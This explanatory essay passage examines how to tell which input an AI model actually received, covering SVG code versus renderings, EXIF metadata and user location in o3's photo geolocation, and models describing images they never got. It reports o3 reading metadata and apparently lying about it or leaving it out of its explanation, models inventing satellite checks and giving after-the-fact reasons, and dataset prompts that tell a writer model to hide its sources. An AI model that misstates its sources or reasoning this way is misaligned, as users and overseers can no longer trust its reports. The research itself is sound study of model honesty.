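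Labels of this kind occur in real SVG files. In *VCode* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), models redrew photographs as SVG with the help of object-detection software. The software supplied the name of each object, and the model could write it into the code as a label, such as "bird", beside the shapes. A later reader of that code could name the bird even if the drawing looked nothing like one.

Details that show the model received the picture are harder to find. The browser computes the picture from the code, so in principle nearly everything visible can be worked out from the code. The exceptions are details that the viewing software adds, such as a substitute for a missing font. Unlike a canary hidden in the code, a canary in the picture will normally be present in both. A visible detail can therefore suggest that the model saw the picture only if models find it hard to work out from the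 code. That difficulty has to be measured, and it changes as models improve.

### What models can recover from the code

*Can Large Language Models Understand Symbolic Graphics Programs?* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SGP-Bench, a test for this. GPT-4o looked at the rendered pictures of 1,085 SVG programs and wrote four multiple-choice questions about each. People then checked the questions. The models being tested received only the code and the questions. Each question had four options, so random guessing would score 25%.

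The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 67.4% of the questions correctly. It did best on colour, at 89.1%, which is unsurprising because SVG code often states colours directly. It scored 58.4% on counting and 50.5% on what the picture as a whole represented. GPT-4o scored 78.7% on the last kind of question, but it had written the questions, which may have helped it.

The models might have memorised some of the files from the web. To check, the researchers shifted and rotated the drawings, which changed the coordinates throughout the code but left the pictures looking almost the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell only to 64.9%, so memorised code probably explains little of its performance.

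In a second, much harder test, models were given 1,000 SVG programs that draw digits resembling handwriting and had to name each digit. The code traces the outline of each thick stroke, so even a 1 is a long, thin closed curve, and there are no separate parts with an obvious meaning. GPT-4o scored 13.0%, against 10% for random guessing, although people easily recognise the rendered digits.

For a model like GPT-4o in 2024, naming such a digit correctly was useful evidence that it had received the picture. If the model could name 98% of the digits from images (an assumed figure), the likelihood ratio would be 0.98 / 0.13, or about 7.5. The ratio for one digit could never be much above 10, because a guess is right one time in ten. Three correct digits in a row would raise it to more than 400 if the answers were independent.

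This kind of evidence loses its value as models get better at reading code. *InternVL3.5* (2025) reports that two openly available models, with 30 and 38 billion parameters, scored nearly 70% on SGP-Bench, slightly above the best proprietary model's result from a year earlier. Those scores cover the general questions, so they don't show whether the digits had become easier for models.

Performance also depends heavily on the drawing. *SVGenius* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) sorted 300 icons into three levels by code complexity and asked four-option multiple-choice questions about them. On questions about colours, shapes, positions and quantities, GPT-4o scored 82.7% for easy icons, 35.5% for medium ones and 42.2% for hard ones. The rise from medium to hard is probably noise. All the published scores for hard icons are multiples of 1/45, which suggests that each is based on at most 45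 questions.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 80.3% to 33.3% on the same questions, but on questions about what an icon means or is used for, it scored 77.8% for easy icons and 71.1% for hard ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed nearly the opposite pattern on SGP-Bench, where it did best on colour and worst on overall meaning. A description that gets the subject right and the visible details wrong is therefore not reliable evidence that the model read the code, and neither is the reverse.

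Multiple-choice scores also don't measure what a model would write when asked for a description. In *Uni-MMMU*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave models raw SVG code and asked for a short description of the scene. An AI judge compared the objects, counts, colours and layout in each description with the correct rendering. Accuracy ranged from 17% to 75% across models, so the stronger models could often correctly describe a picture they had received only as code.

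### Code, rendering and original compared

Zhou, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Coding Agents Go in Visual Generation?*, compared the channels directly. They had GPT-6 Astra redraw 200 images as SVG before it received a question about each one. In separate sessions, Astra then answered from the original image, the SVG code alone or the rendered SVG. It got 74.0% right from the original, 69.0% from the code and 65.0% from the rendering.

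For these questions, a correct answer is almost no evidence of whether Astra received the code or its rendering. The likelihood ratio for the rendering over the code is 0.65 / 0.69 = 0.94, close to 1. The difference is eight questions out of 200 and could be due to chance.

The result may not apply to SVG files from other sources. Astra wrote the code itself, so it could have stored its own interpretation of the image as text or labels, like the "cat" above. Zhou and colleagues suggest that explicit text, coordinates and object properties made the relevant information easier to find. A designer's code with unlabelled shapes might help the model less.

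A model's mistakes may sometimes be better evidence of which input channel it used than its correct answers. In one example, Astra counted three buttons on a garment in the original photograph but correctly found four in its own SVG code, where each button was a separate mark. Qiu and colleagues had earlier altered an optical illusion so that one of two circles was actually larger. OpenAI's o1 chose the wrong circle when given the image and the right one when given the code, where it could compare the sizes as numbers. An error typical of sight could therefore suggest that a model used the image, but these are selected examples, and nobody has measured how often such errors occur in each channel.

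None of these studies tested whether a model that receives only code says that it sees an image, and no other known study has. *Uni-MMMU* came close, because its models described scenes from code alone, but the judge scored the content of the descriptions and ignored wording such as "I can see". A model might well use such wording without receiving an image, since many descriptions in its training data were written by people looking at pictures.

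A future test would also have to distinguish "The image shows a grey circle" from "I can see a grey circle." The first can accurately describe an SVG file even if the model read only its code, because the file defines an image. The second comes closer to a claim about the input channel. Counting how often each phrase appears in matched runs with the code and with the rendering would give a separate likelihood ratio for each.

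## Photographs: pixels, location metadata and what the model knows about the user

A photograph's file, like an Office document, holds information that viewing software does not normally display. Cameras and phones store it in a standard format called EXIF, which can record the camera model, exposure settings, exact time and GPS coordinates, according to *Self-Supervised AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025). In April 2025, these coordinates were central to a public dispute about a model's explanations of how it located photographs.

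The writer Kelsey Piper gave o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, a photograph of an ordinary-looking beach. o3 correctly identified it as Marina State Beach in Monterey, California, and gave the tan sand, medium surf and frequent winter cloud as its reasons. Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* recounts that commenters suspected this explanation was false. They thought o3 might have found the location in hidden metadata, in earlier conversations with Piper, or through her IP address, which reveals the rough location of an internet connection.

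The explanation could not show whether o3 had used the picture or the coordinates. The model would have written about sand and sky if it had worked from the picture, but it could have written the same thing from the coordinates, because a model given a location in Monterey can easily list what beaches there look like. The likelihood ratio of the explanation is therefore close to 1.

### How EXIF data could reach o3

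EXIF data are not in the pixels, so they reach the model only if the software that processes the upload passes them on or the model opens the file with a tool. o3 had such a tool in ChatGPT. *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining* (Willison, 2025) describes what o3 did with a photograph from El Granada, a small town on the Californian coast. For more than six minutes, o3 wrote Python code to crop and enlarge parts of the picture, including a car's number plate. One command printed the picture's size, 3456 by 4608 pixels, and code that can open a file to measure it can usually read its EXIF data as well.

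A log of these commands and their results records what information they gave the model. If the log includes a command that printed the GPS fields, the model received the coordinates, regardless of its later output. The absence of such a command is informative only if the log is complete, and the conversation Willison shared left out most of the Python code.

ChatGPT shows o3's comments on its work alongside the code, and the comments are less reliable than the code. In Willison's run, o3 first wrote that it could not see images and would rely on the metadata, and it gave the resolution as 1024 by 768. It then described the house, the fence and the hills, so the image had evidently arrived and o3's first statement about its input was wrong. The resolution may also have been a guess, though its proportions match those of Willison's picture turned on its side.

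The sceptics seem to have been right in at least one case. Willison later added that a user called vessenes had reported o3 reading the EXIF data and lying about it, although the step was visible in the thinking trace. In the Hacker News thread *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and entertaining*, vessenes wrote only that o3 extracted the data and "wasn't ashamed" when challenged, so it is unclear whether o3 denied reading the tags or left them out of its explanation. Researchers have since studied similar omissions by planting metadata hints in written questions.

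Another user in the thread removed the coordinates from a photograph but left the time. o3 wrote a program to extract the time zone and used it to narrow down the location. Metadata can therefore still help a model locate a photograph when only the GPS fields have been deleted.

Willison had a stronger reason than o3's own explanation to believe that the model had not read his coordinates. o3 first guessed Cambria, about 200 miles from the correct location, El Granada. It would hardly have made that mistake if it had used the coordinates.

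### Patterson's rounds and the false coordinates

Sam Patterson tested whether o3 was relying on location metadata. He plays GeoGuessr, a game that shows players a Google Street View scene and asks them to mark its location, and ranks just below the top division. He said in the Hacker News thread that he gave o3 screenshots because a screenshot is a new file without the original's EXIF data. One showed a random spot near Wichita, Kansas, and o3 located it correctly.

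Patterson had reason to be careful. In an earlier project to measure how well models identify where an image was taken, even weak models did suspiciously well. His team then noticed that its software was putting the location in the file names.

Patterson then played five rounds against o3. Willison (2025) reports in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* that o3 was closer in only two rounds but narrowly won on points, because its guesses in those two were very close. Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player* quotes Patterson as saying that o3 named all five countries correctly and twice came within a few hundred metres of the location.

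Finally, Patterson wrote false GPS coordinates into the EXIF data and reminded o3 to use Python to read them. Patterson reported that o3 still found the real locations. When the coordinates pointed to Bangkok, o3 replied, as Willison quotes it, that this was "obviously nowhere near the Andean coffee-zone scene in the photo" and suggested that the metadata were fake or out of date.

The reply shows that the false coordinates reached o3, since nothing in an Andean scene would suggest Bangkok, but o3 did not rely on them for its answer. A log correctly showing that o3 had read the tags would therefore have misled readers about how it reached that answer.

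Patterson estimated that he ran about 20 test rounds in total. Even if all 20 had contained false coordinates and o3 had never followed them, it could still follow them as often as 14% of the time (the 95% upper bound, assuming independent rounds). With five such rounds, the bound is 45%. The match against Patterson is also weak evidence about who is better, because a player who is closer in two rounds out of five could be closer in anywhere from about 5% to 85% of rounds in the long run.

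The false coordinates were also easy to reject. A model that can tell the Andes from Bangkok might still use coordinates that are correct or only a few kilometres off. A harder test would place the false coordinates in a neighbouring town and check whether the model's guesses move towards them.

Web search was another alternative to visual reasoning, besides metadata. In the Austrian round, o3 searched the web and found a website that named the town. Patterson thought the search had mattered there, but he later repeated the two rounds in which o3 had searched, this time without web access, and reported nearly identical guesses.

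### Alexander's controls

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, tried to block several input channels at once. The table lists each step he took with his pictures and the explanation it was meant to rule out.

| Control | Explanation it was meant to exclude |
|---|---|
| Pasted a screenshot of each picture into Microsoft Paint and saved it as a new file | EXIF data |
| Used old personal photographs that were not online, except for the first picture | A copy of the picture in the training data or on the web |
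| Included only one picture from within 1,000 miles of his location | His IP address or earlier conversations |
| Flipped every picture left to right | A match with Street View images |

Astral Codex Ten reports that o3 named the right region for the first picture, a featureless plain near the border of Texas and New Mexico, though its more specific guess was about 110 miles off. It correctly placed a picture of rocks and a home-made flag near Gorak Shep in Nepal. But it mistook a dormitory room in California for one in Ohio, a lawn in Michigan for one in the Pacific Northwest, and the Mekong River for the Ganges. It also guessed that Alexander's old house in Michigan was in a suburb of Minneapolis.

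These results make it hard to believe that o3 depended on hidden coordinates, but they do not show that it identified the Nepalese location from the rocks. One reader, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*, pointed out that the area around Mount Everest is an obvious guess for where somebody would plant a flag and photograph it. Alexander doubted this explanation because o3's reasoning mentioned the trail he had walked, and because o3 later recognised a similar picture of Mount Fuji, though it failed to recognise one of Mount Olympus.

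Another reader tested o3 on ten photographs without metadata. It was within about 3 km on four of them, including a resort in Costa Rica and a state park in Maryland, but at least 3,800 km off on three. The median error was about 255 km. The reader concluded that o3 did best on tourist destinations, and its training data probably contain many pictures of them. If so, part of its success comes from knowledge gained in training, and an explanation based on vegetation or rock type may leave this out.

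### The user's location as a hidden channel

Stripping a photo's metadata does not remove the information a product gives the model about the user. Willison had to turn off ChatGPT's memory to stop o3 from using his previous conversations. He discovered only after publishing his post that o3 also had his approximate location, Half Moon Bay. In his example, o3 had guessed Cambria first and "Half Moon Bay–El Granada" second, so the correct part of its answer may have come from that location data.

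Willison then repeated the test with photographs from Madagascar and Buenos Aires that had no EXIF data, and found the answers convincing. Both places are thousands of miles from his home, so the model could not have got those answers from his location.

Patterson had a similar experience with a photograph of a local trail. o3 named the exact trailhead, and when he asked how, its answer mentioned that he lived nearby. That answer is better evidence of delivery than a remark about vegetation, because a model without information about the user would seldom give that reason. It is weaker evidence about origin and reliance, because o3 might have recognised the trail first and brought up his home only when he asked it to explain. In the Hacker News thread, Willison dismissed such follow-up questions, arguing that the model just produces a convincing rationale from the conversation so far.

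A model's answer may also reveal the channel when the user hasn't asked about it. When Willison gave his photograph to Gemini, the answer included the statement that its "current location context" was El Granada. When he gave the same photograph to Gemini 2.5 Pro through Google's API, the answer was a restaurant patio in Cayucos. The difference suggests that the first answer depended on the location context, though the two runs may also have used different models.

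Zhang and Wang (2026), in *GeoContext*, measured how strongly models rely on what a user tells them about a location. They gave five VLMs street-level photographs from 109 sites in 30 cities, with or without the sentence "I took this photo near X". The hint was always true but imprecise, with X between 0.5 and 6 km away. They divided the error of each answer by the distance between X and the true location, so a model that simply answers X gets a ratio of 1.

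When the image gave little information, the median ratio was 1.00, meaning the models essentially repeated the hint. When the image was more informative, the ratio fell to between 0.24 and 0.69, depending on the model. The models repeated a distant hint almost as often as a near one. One of the five models was measurably less accurate with the true hint than without it.

The user could see the hint in this experiment. A product that inserts the user's town into the prompt could have the same effect without the user noticing, and the effect would be strongest for the featureless scenes that make o3's success look most impressive. Telling the model to ignore the town may not help much. Zhang and Wang's models followed a warning that the user might be wrong, but this improved their answers only when the image was informative.

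### Invented checks and plausible reasons

Piper prompted o3 to work only from pixels, with web searches allowed, and to flag any accidental use of EXIF data or the user's IP address. The prompt also included the warning "You tend to imagine you checked satellite imagery and got confirmation". This describes o3 citing a source it had not used, since it had no access to satellite imagery.

The warning doesn't show how often this happened. Goedecke writes in *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work* that Piper built the prompt by asking o3 how it could have avoided each mistake, so parts of it may rest on o3's account of its errors. Goedecke tested the prompt in 2026 on 200 photographs without EXIF data. The median error was 102 km with Piper's prompt and 83 km with a basic one. With the basic prompt, o3 came within 100 km on 109 of the 200, which is much stronger evidence than Patterson's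 rounds that it could locate photographs without metadata. GPT-5.5 came within 100 km on only 77.

Goedecke scored only the locations, but *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) also checked the reasons VLMs gave for them. Three expert GeoGuessr players, including the 2025 world champion, wrote 800 explanations for 500 scenes. A language model then compared each VLM's reasons with an expert's, scoring how many of the VLM's reasons matched the expert's and how many of the expert's reasons the VLM gave. The F1 score combines the two on a scale from 0 to 100.

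The researchers also recreated what the sceptics had accused o3 of doing. They gave a language model the city and country but not the image, and asked it to write a visual explanation.

| Who wrote the explanation | F1 score | Correct country |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 56.7 | 90–97% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.7 | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4 | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 42.3 | 88% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 24.0 | 58% |
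| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.4 | 64% |
| Language model told the location but not shown the image | 18.1 | – |

The two small open models named the right country more often than not, but their reasons resembled the experts' only slightly more than invented reasons did. The larger models clearly did better, so their reasons usually contained information from the picture. But Talreja and colleagues observed that low-scoring explanations often started from the conclusion and then justified it. They also list "false tool use" among the main kinds of error, which fits Piper's warning.

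A high score shows that a model's reasons resemble an expert's, but not that those reasons produced the answer. A model could recognise a town from a shop sign and then explain its answer by describing bollards and soil.

Editing the picture comes closer to testing whether the model relies on it. *Not Where You Think* (2026) took 525 ordinary photographs without metadata and edited a few small, distinctive clues in each to suggest a different place. The models' precise guesses became much less accurate. *GeoCloak* (2026) also edits visual clues, to protect privacy, and explicitly excludes GPS tags. Such edits show that the answer depended on something in the pixels, but they were chosen to mislead the model as effectively as possible. To check a model's explanation, an experimenter would have to edit the features it named and compare the effect with that of editing features it didn't mention.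 No known study has done this on files that also contain false EXIF coordinates.

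## Images that were never supplied

In the tests with o3, the model always received the photograph, and the dispute was about what else it had received. Tests that withhold the image measure how often a model describes an image it never received, which is the other term in the likelihood ratio.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) credits the term "mirage" to Asadi and colleagues at Stanford University, who published such a test in March 2026. Their test used OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5.

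### Two hundred questions without a picture

The team assembled Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions with ten in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, license plates and floor plans. Each question asks about a picture, for example "What is the license plate number shown?" The team sent the questions through developer APIs with no picture attached and no hint that one was missing.

With no image supplied, GPT-5 wrote an orderly report on a normal chest X-ray. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas number plate as BYR 3342 and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd, also without images. When asked the same question about a missing tissue slide, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, each with anatomical details that fit its answer.

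These details are as specific as a canary, but nobody planted them, so they are not evidence that the model received an image. Only someone with the original photograph can check a plate number in the answer.

GPT-5 also served as the judge. It checked whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty, and responses that did neither counted as mirages. "Kidney tissue" would count as a mirage, and so would "I can see kidney tissue in the image". The mirage rate measures how often a model answers without either caveat, which is related to how often it claims to see something but isn't the same.

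The wording of the prompt strongly affected the mirage rate. An instruction to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data" raised it for nearly every model. The line "Number of attachments: 1" also raised it sharply. Models noticed the missing image more often in the companies' chat products than through the APIs, but the attachment line seemed to remove this advantage.

The software that processes uploaded files might add a line to the prompt saying that an image is attached. If the upload then fails, that line is false, and a model that says it has an image may be repeating it.

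### How much accuracy remains without images

The Stanford team also ran standard image benchmarks with the images removed and the prompts unchanged. The table shows accuracy without and with images, calculated from the team's published counts, and the share of accuracy that remained without the images.

| Model | MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | MicroVQA (microscopy) |
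|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 47.9% vs 76.0% (63% kept) | 43.9% vs 65.5% (67% kept) | 43.8% vs 61.5% (71% kept) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% vs 68.0% (73% kept) | 49.2% vs 65.9% (75% kept) | 44.9% vs 63.5% (71% kept) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% vs 81.0% (55% kept) | 37.9% vs 77.8% (49% kept) | 32.1% vs 68.8% (47% kept) |

Some of the accuracy without images is luck, since the two medical and scientific benchmarks have five answer options and random guessing would score about 20%. For Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA, that would be 29% of its accuracy with images. The team also states that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. The counts for Gemini 3 Pro don't fit this on MedXpertQA-MM (37.9% without images and 39.9 points gained) or MicroVQA (32.1% and 36.7 points), perhaps because they come from a different set of runs.

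A correct answer about a picture is often weak evidence that the model received it. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 65.9% of MedXpertQA-MM questions correctly with the images and 49.2% without them, so a correct answer is only about 1.3 times as likely when the model has the image.

In its most extreme example, the team trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model that accepts only text, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On a held-out test set, it outperformed the leading multimodal models and radiologists. It must have learned patterns in the wording of the questions and options. Because the model was trained on this benchmark, its score doesn't show how well an ordinary model would guess, but it does show how much of the answer the text can contain.

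To remove such questions, the team proposes B-Clean, which discards every question that at least one of the models under comparison answers correctly without its image. This removed 74% to 77% of the questions in each of the three benchmarks in the table. Guessing could account for some of these removals, since three models guessing independently among five options would cause B-Clean to discard 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of questions.

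The remaining questions are also an unusual selection. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA with images, below the 20% expected from guessing, possibly because B-Clean keeps questions whose wording leads all three models to a wrong answer. As the team says, the cleaned scores are useful only for comparing the models that took part in the cleaning.

### Telling the model to guess

The Stanford team then gave GPT-5.1 the same questions without images, but added a sentence to the prompt saying the image had been removed and asking for a best guess with a reason. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 subject categories, better in five and equally well in two. Assuming the categories are independent, a split this uneven would occur about once in 1,000 experiments if both prompts worked equally well.

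The team interprets this as two modes of operation. A model that treats the image as missing guesses cautiously from the question, while a model in a mirage behaves as though it had an image and uses patterns it otherwise ignores.

GPT-5.1 behaved differently when told in words that the image was absent, but this does not show that it had failed to register the absence before. An API request without an image contains no image tokens, so the information was available. GPT-5.1 could have registered it and still answered the question as asked, since the prompt contained no invitation to object.

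The new sentence also combined a statement that the image was missing with an instruction to guess and a request for a reason. An instruction to guess might make a model put less effort into its answer, whether or not it has been told that the image is missing. To separate these effects, an experimenter could tell the model that the image is missing but ask it to work out the answer as carefully as possible. The team describes its explanation as inferential and calls for further experiments.

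### Whether the model merely goes along with the question

The question "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" presupposes an X-ray, so a model that describes one when none was supplied may just be cooperating, as a person might when asked to imagine a scene. Evidence on this objection comes from changing how freely the model may answer and from asking it about the image directly.

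In the first test, OpenAI removes the images from CharXiv, a benchmark about scientific charts, and measures how often a model answers anyway. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking answered without the images more often than its predecessor, partly because some prompts had strict output rules such as "Only output an integer". A model that obeys this rule cannot say that the chart is missing, so OpenAI also ran the test with more lenient rules. The table includes earlier figures from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5*. Its last column gives the highest possible likelihood ratio for "the model answered" as evidence that the image arrived, assuming that the model always answers when it has the image.

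| Model | Output rules | Answered without the image | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Not specified | 86.7% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5 | Not specified | 9% | 11 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Strict | 34.3% | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Lenient | 34.1% | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Strict | 88.8% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Lenient | 54% | 1.9 |

Strict rules account for about 35 of the 89 percentage points for GPT-5.2, and for essentially nothing for GPT-5.1. The objection is therefore partly right for GPT-5.2, but that model still answered more than half of the time under lenient rules. Lenient rules also differ from telling the model that it may reply "no image received", and OpenAI does not report a test that did this.

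The figures for o3 and GPT-5 count confident answers, whereas the later figures count attempts to answer, so the rise from 9% to 34% may partly reflect a change in scoring. The difference between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 is harder to attribute to scoring because both took the same test. A user who had learned to assume that an image was present unless one version reported it missing would have had to check that assumption again with the next version.

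In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 VLMs, including more recent ones. They paired each question with the right image, a wrong image from the same field, a wrong image from another field, or a plain black image. In one condition the prompt was ordinary, and in the other it also asked the model to classify the image as related, unrelated or blank.

Miah and colleagues report mirages as a share of all items. A quarter of the items have the right image, so a model that always answers has a mirage rate of 75%. The table converts their rates to shares of the items with a wrong or blank image.

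| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that also asks for a classification |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 95% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 99% | 81% |

The drop for the strongest models suggests that they could usually tell the image was unsuitable but did not mention it unless asked. This supports the objection that they were going along with the question. The objection explains much less for Gemma 3 4B, because that model still called most of the wrong images related when asked directly.

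The size of the drop is uncertain because the two columns were scored differently. With the ordinary prompt, an AI judge checked only whether the reply expressed uncertainty, so a confident reply that correctly described the wrong image might have counted as a mirage. With the second prompt, the score depended only on the model's label. A model can also get a low rate by rejecting everything. Phi-3.5-Vision had a rate of 12% with the second prompt, but it labelled nearly all images unrelated, including the right ones.

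A black image differs from a missing image because the ingestion stack delivers it and the model receives image tokens. The statement "I received an image" would therefore be true, but any content the model reported seeing in the image would be false.

A model may produce the same X-ray report whether it is knowingly playing along or has failed to notice that the image is missing. Both possibilities make the report weaker evidence that the model received an image. The objection matters more for the remedy. If the model can tell whether an image is missing when asked, the user can ask "Did you receive an image, and is it blank or unrelated?" before asking about the fracture.

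Repeating the original question detects unsuitable images less reliably than the model's own classification. Miah and colleagues sampled 11 answers per question from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and checked whether the answers varied more in meaning when the image was wrong or blank. Each method's score is the probability that it ranks a random unsuitable image as more suspicious than a random suitable one, so chance is 0.5. Variation in meaning scored 0.61, consistency across rephrased questions scored 0.55, and the model's own classification scored 0.82.

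### Looking for mirages inside the model

When a model describes an image it was never given, its behaviour alone can't show whether it has formed something like a picture or is just completing a familiar kind of text. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for differences in the activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. Activations are the numbers that a network computes at each layer as it processes tokens.

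They had GPT-4o mini rephrase each benchmark question four times without changing its meaning, then ran every version with and without the image. If both runs gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the answer given with the image "mirage-like". If the model replied without the image that it could not answer, they labelled the answer given with the image "non-mirage". For some pictures, rephrasing the question changed the label, which gave them pairs of oppositely labelled answers to nearly the same question about the same picture.

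The labels are only a proxy. A model could read the picture properly and still arrive at the answer it would have guessed.

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and uses the total to predict the label. The researchers compared it with a Naive Bayes classifier, which uses only the words of the response. If the word-based classifier did equally well, the probe might be detecting only differences in wording. In a balanced test, chance accuracy is 50%.

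| Model and questions | Linear probe | Words only |
|---|---|---|
| Ovis, radiology questions | 75.0% | 61.9% |
| Ovis, all three benchmarks | 72.2% | 64.9% |
| Qwen, radiology questions | 72.0% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, all three benchmarks | 61.2% | 52.2% |

So the activations contain some information about the label that the word-based classifier doesn't capture, but the advantage is modest and depends on training with the pairs. When the researchers trained on all labelled answers instead, the word-based classifier did better than the linear probe, with 75.7% against 71.4% for Ovis.

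A different probe, which used the change in activations between the runs with and without the image, reached 96% to 97% on the radiology questions. The researchers assigned the labels partly according to whether the model declined to answer in the run without the image. If the activations from that run covered the response, as their description of the method suggests, the probe could have scored well by recognising the refusal.

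Ben-Levi and colleagues argue that mirages are two different failures. In one, which they call textual bias, the model ignores visual information and answers from the question. In the other, the spurious image, the model builds false visual content internally and answers from that. The probes worked best on the radiology questions, whose text offers few clues to the answer. An AI annotator judged that 98% of the radiology questions behind mirage-like answers needed the image, compared with 58% and 50% on the other two benchmarks. They infer that radiology mirages are mostly spurious images, while the other benchmarks mix both kinds, which makes the probes less accurate.

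Their follow-up test did not clearly support this. They trained separate probes on questions that did and did not seem to need the image, which should have separated the two kinds, but accuracy stayed at about 60%. They also found no sign of mirages in the vision encoder, the part of the network that processes pictures, or in the layers that connect it to the language model. If a false picture exists, it seems to form later, in the language model.

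The abstract presents the two failures as a finding, but the conclusion calls them a hypothesis that needs causal tests. For example, researchers could alter the supposed false picture inside the network and check whether the description changes to match. Until such tests are done, "I can see a shadow on the left lung" can't be taken as a report of an internal image, even a false one.

### Training text written as if from sight

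Such phrases may come from the text that developers use to train VLMs. Collecting detailed descriptions from people is expensive, so some projects have had a language model write them from captions and lists of objects with their coordinates. *Instructify* (2025) contains a prompt of this kind under the heading "LLaVA Detail", a reference to LLaVA, an open VLM from 2023. The prompt gives the model five captions and the coordinates of objects, with the instructions "do not mention that the information source is the caption or the bounding box" and "Always answer as if you are directly looking at the image."

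*Align²LLaVA* (2024) gives GPT-4 nearly the same instructions. Those in *SVIT* (2023) are even more explicit. They state that the writer does "not receive the pixel data of the image" and should "describe as if you are directly looking at the image".

The model that wrote the text in these datasets read captions, but it was instructed to write as though it had seen a picture. Anyone who judged its input channel from the text would wrongly conclude that it had seen one.

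It is less clear that this teaches the next model to invent images. During training, the VLM normally receives the picture with the text, so "the image shows two dogs" is appropriate for it to learn. The harm may come from details that a caption mentions but the picture does not show, because the VLM then learns to present knowledge from elsewhere as visible. To measure the effect, researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one on these descriptions and one on versions that name the captions as their source, and compare their mirage rates. No known study has done this.

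Ahmed and colleagues propose a different cause, which would apply even if people had written every description while looking at the picture. Training rewards a VLM for predicting the right answer A from a question Q and an image V. They show that the best model that ignores the image does worse than the best model that uses it by exactly

I(A; V | Q),

the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. Suppose the answer to a type of yes-or-no question is "yes" 90% of the time, and the image always settles it. The image then adds only 0.47 bits per question, compared with 1 bit if the answers were evenly split. The more predictable the answers are, the less a model loses by ignoring the picture.

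They also argue that ordinary training data contain no missing or mismatched images, so the model never learns how to handle them. They suggest that it fills the gap with the kind of image that usually accompanies the question. This could explain the Stanford team's finding that invented medical images were skewed towards serious disease, since images often enter a dataset because they show something noteworthy. However, the team's prompt asked for a "final diagnosis", which may have encouraged the model to find one.

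Ahmed and colleagues tested the remedy by training ten open models, some of them several times, on questions paired with the right image, a black image and two kinds of wrong image. They trained the models to decline to answer unless the image was the right one. The mirage rate on unsuitable images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Black images no longer produced mirages, and most of the remaining mirages involved wrong images from the same field. General training in refusing questions did not have this effect, which supports the idea that the missing examples were the problem.

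The training also made models decline some questions that had the right image, between 3.5% and 25% of them across four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Before training, models were at most 1.1 to 2.2 times as likely to give a substantive answer with a suitable image as with an unsuitable one, depending on the model. After training, the ratio was between roughly 4 and 33, based on combining the worst and best ends of the reported ranges. These ratios cover only black and mismatched images, because the study did not test questions with no image.

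## Telling the image from the caption

A model that receives an image often receives text with it, and it may report something from the text as though it came from the picture. People make similar mistakes about the sources of their memories. In 1993, the psychologists Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay set out what became the leading theory of source monitoring, the process by which people work out where a memory came from.

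*The AI Memory Gap* (2025) summarises the theory that people infer the source of a memory from its qualities: sensory detail, time and place, emotion, and traces of the mental work that produced it. A woman who remembers the screech of brakes and the corner where she stood will conclude that she saw the accident rather than read about it. When these qualities don't settle the matter, people rely on cues such as how familiar the memory feels or how easily it comes to mind, and they make more mistakes. Programmers, for example, often mistake code they copied for code they wrote. People's confidence in these judgments is only weakly related to their accuracy.

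A language model has an advantage in one respect, because its input is still in its context when it answers. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models whether they had generated a word themselves or been given it. Every model correctly identified all of its own words, which the paper attributes to those words still being in context. For supplied words, Llama 3.3 70B identified 94.4% in one version of the test and 100% in another, but Gemma 3 12B fell to 47.9%, about chance. Much of the error came from misreading the word. Without a misreading, even Gemma's predicted accuracy was 90.9%.

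If Gemma called all the other supplied words its own, it said "I generated this word" of about half the supplied words, so that statement has a likelihood ratio of only 1 / 0.521 = 1.9. "This word was supplied" is much stronger evidence, because Gemma never said it of a word it had generated.

### Asking for one of two sources

Both sources in that test were text. Telling a picture from its caption is harder to test because the two usually agree. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) describes the same difficulty with documents and a model's memory, as in the Berlin example.

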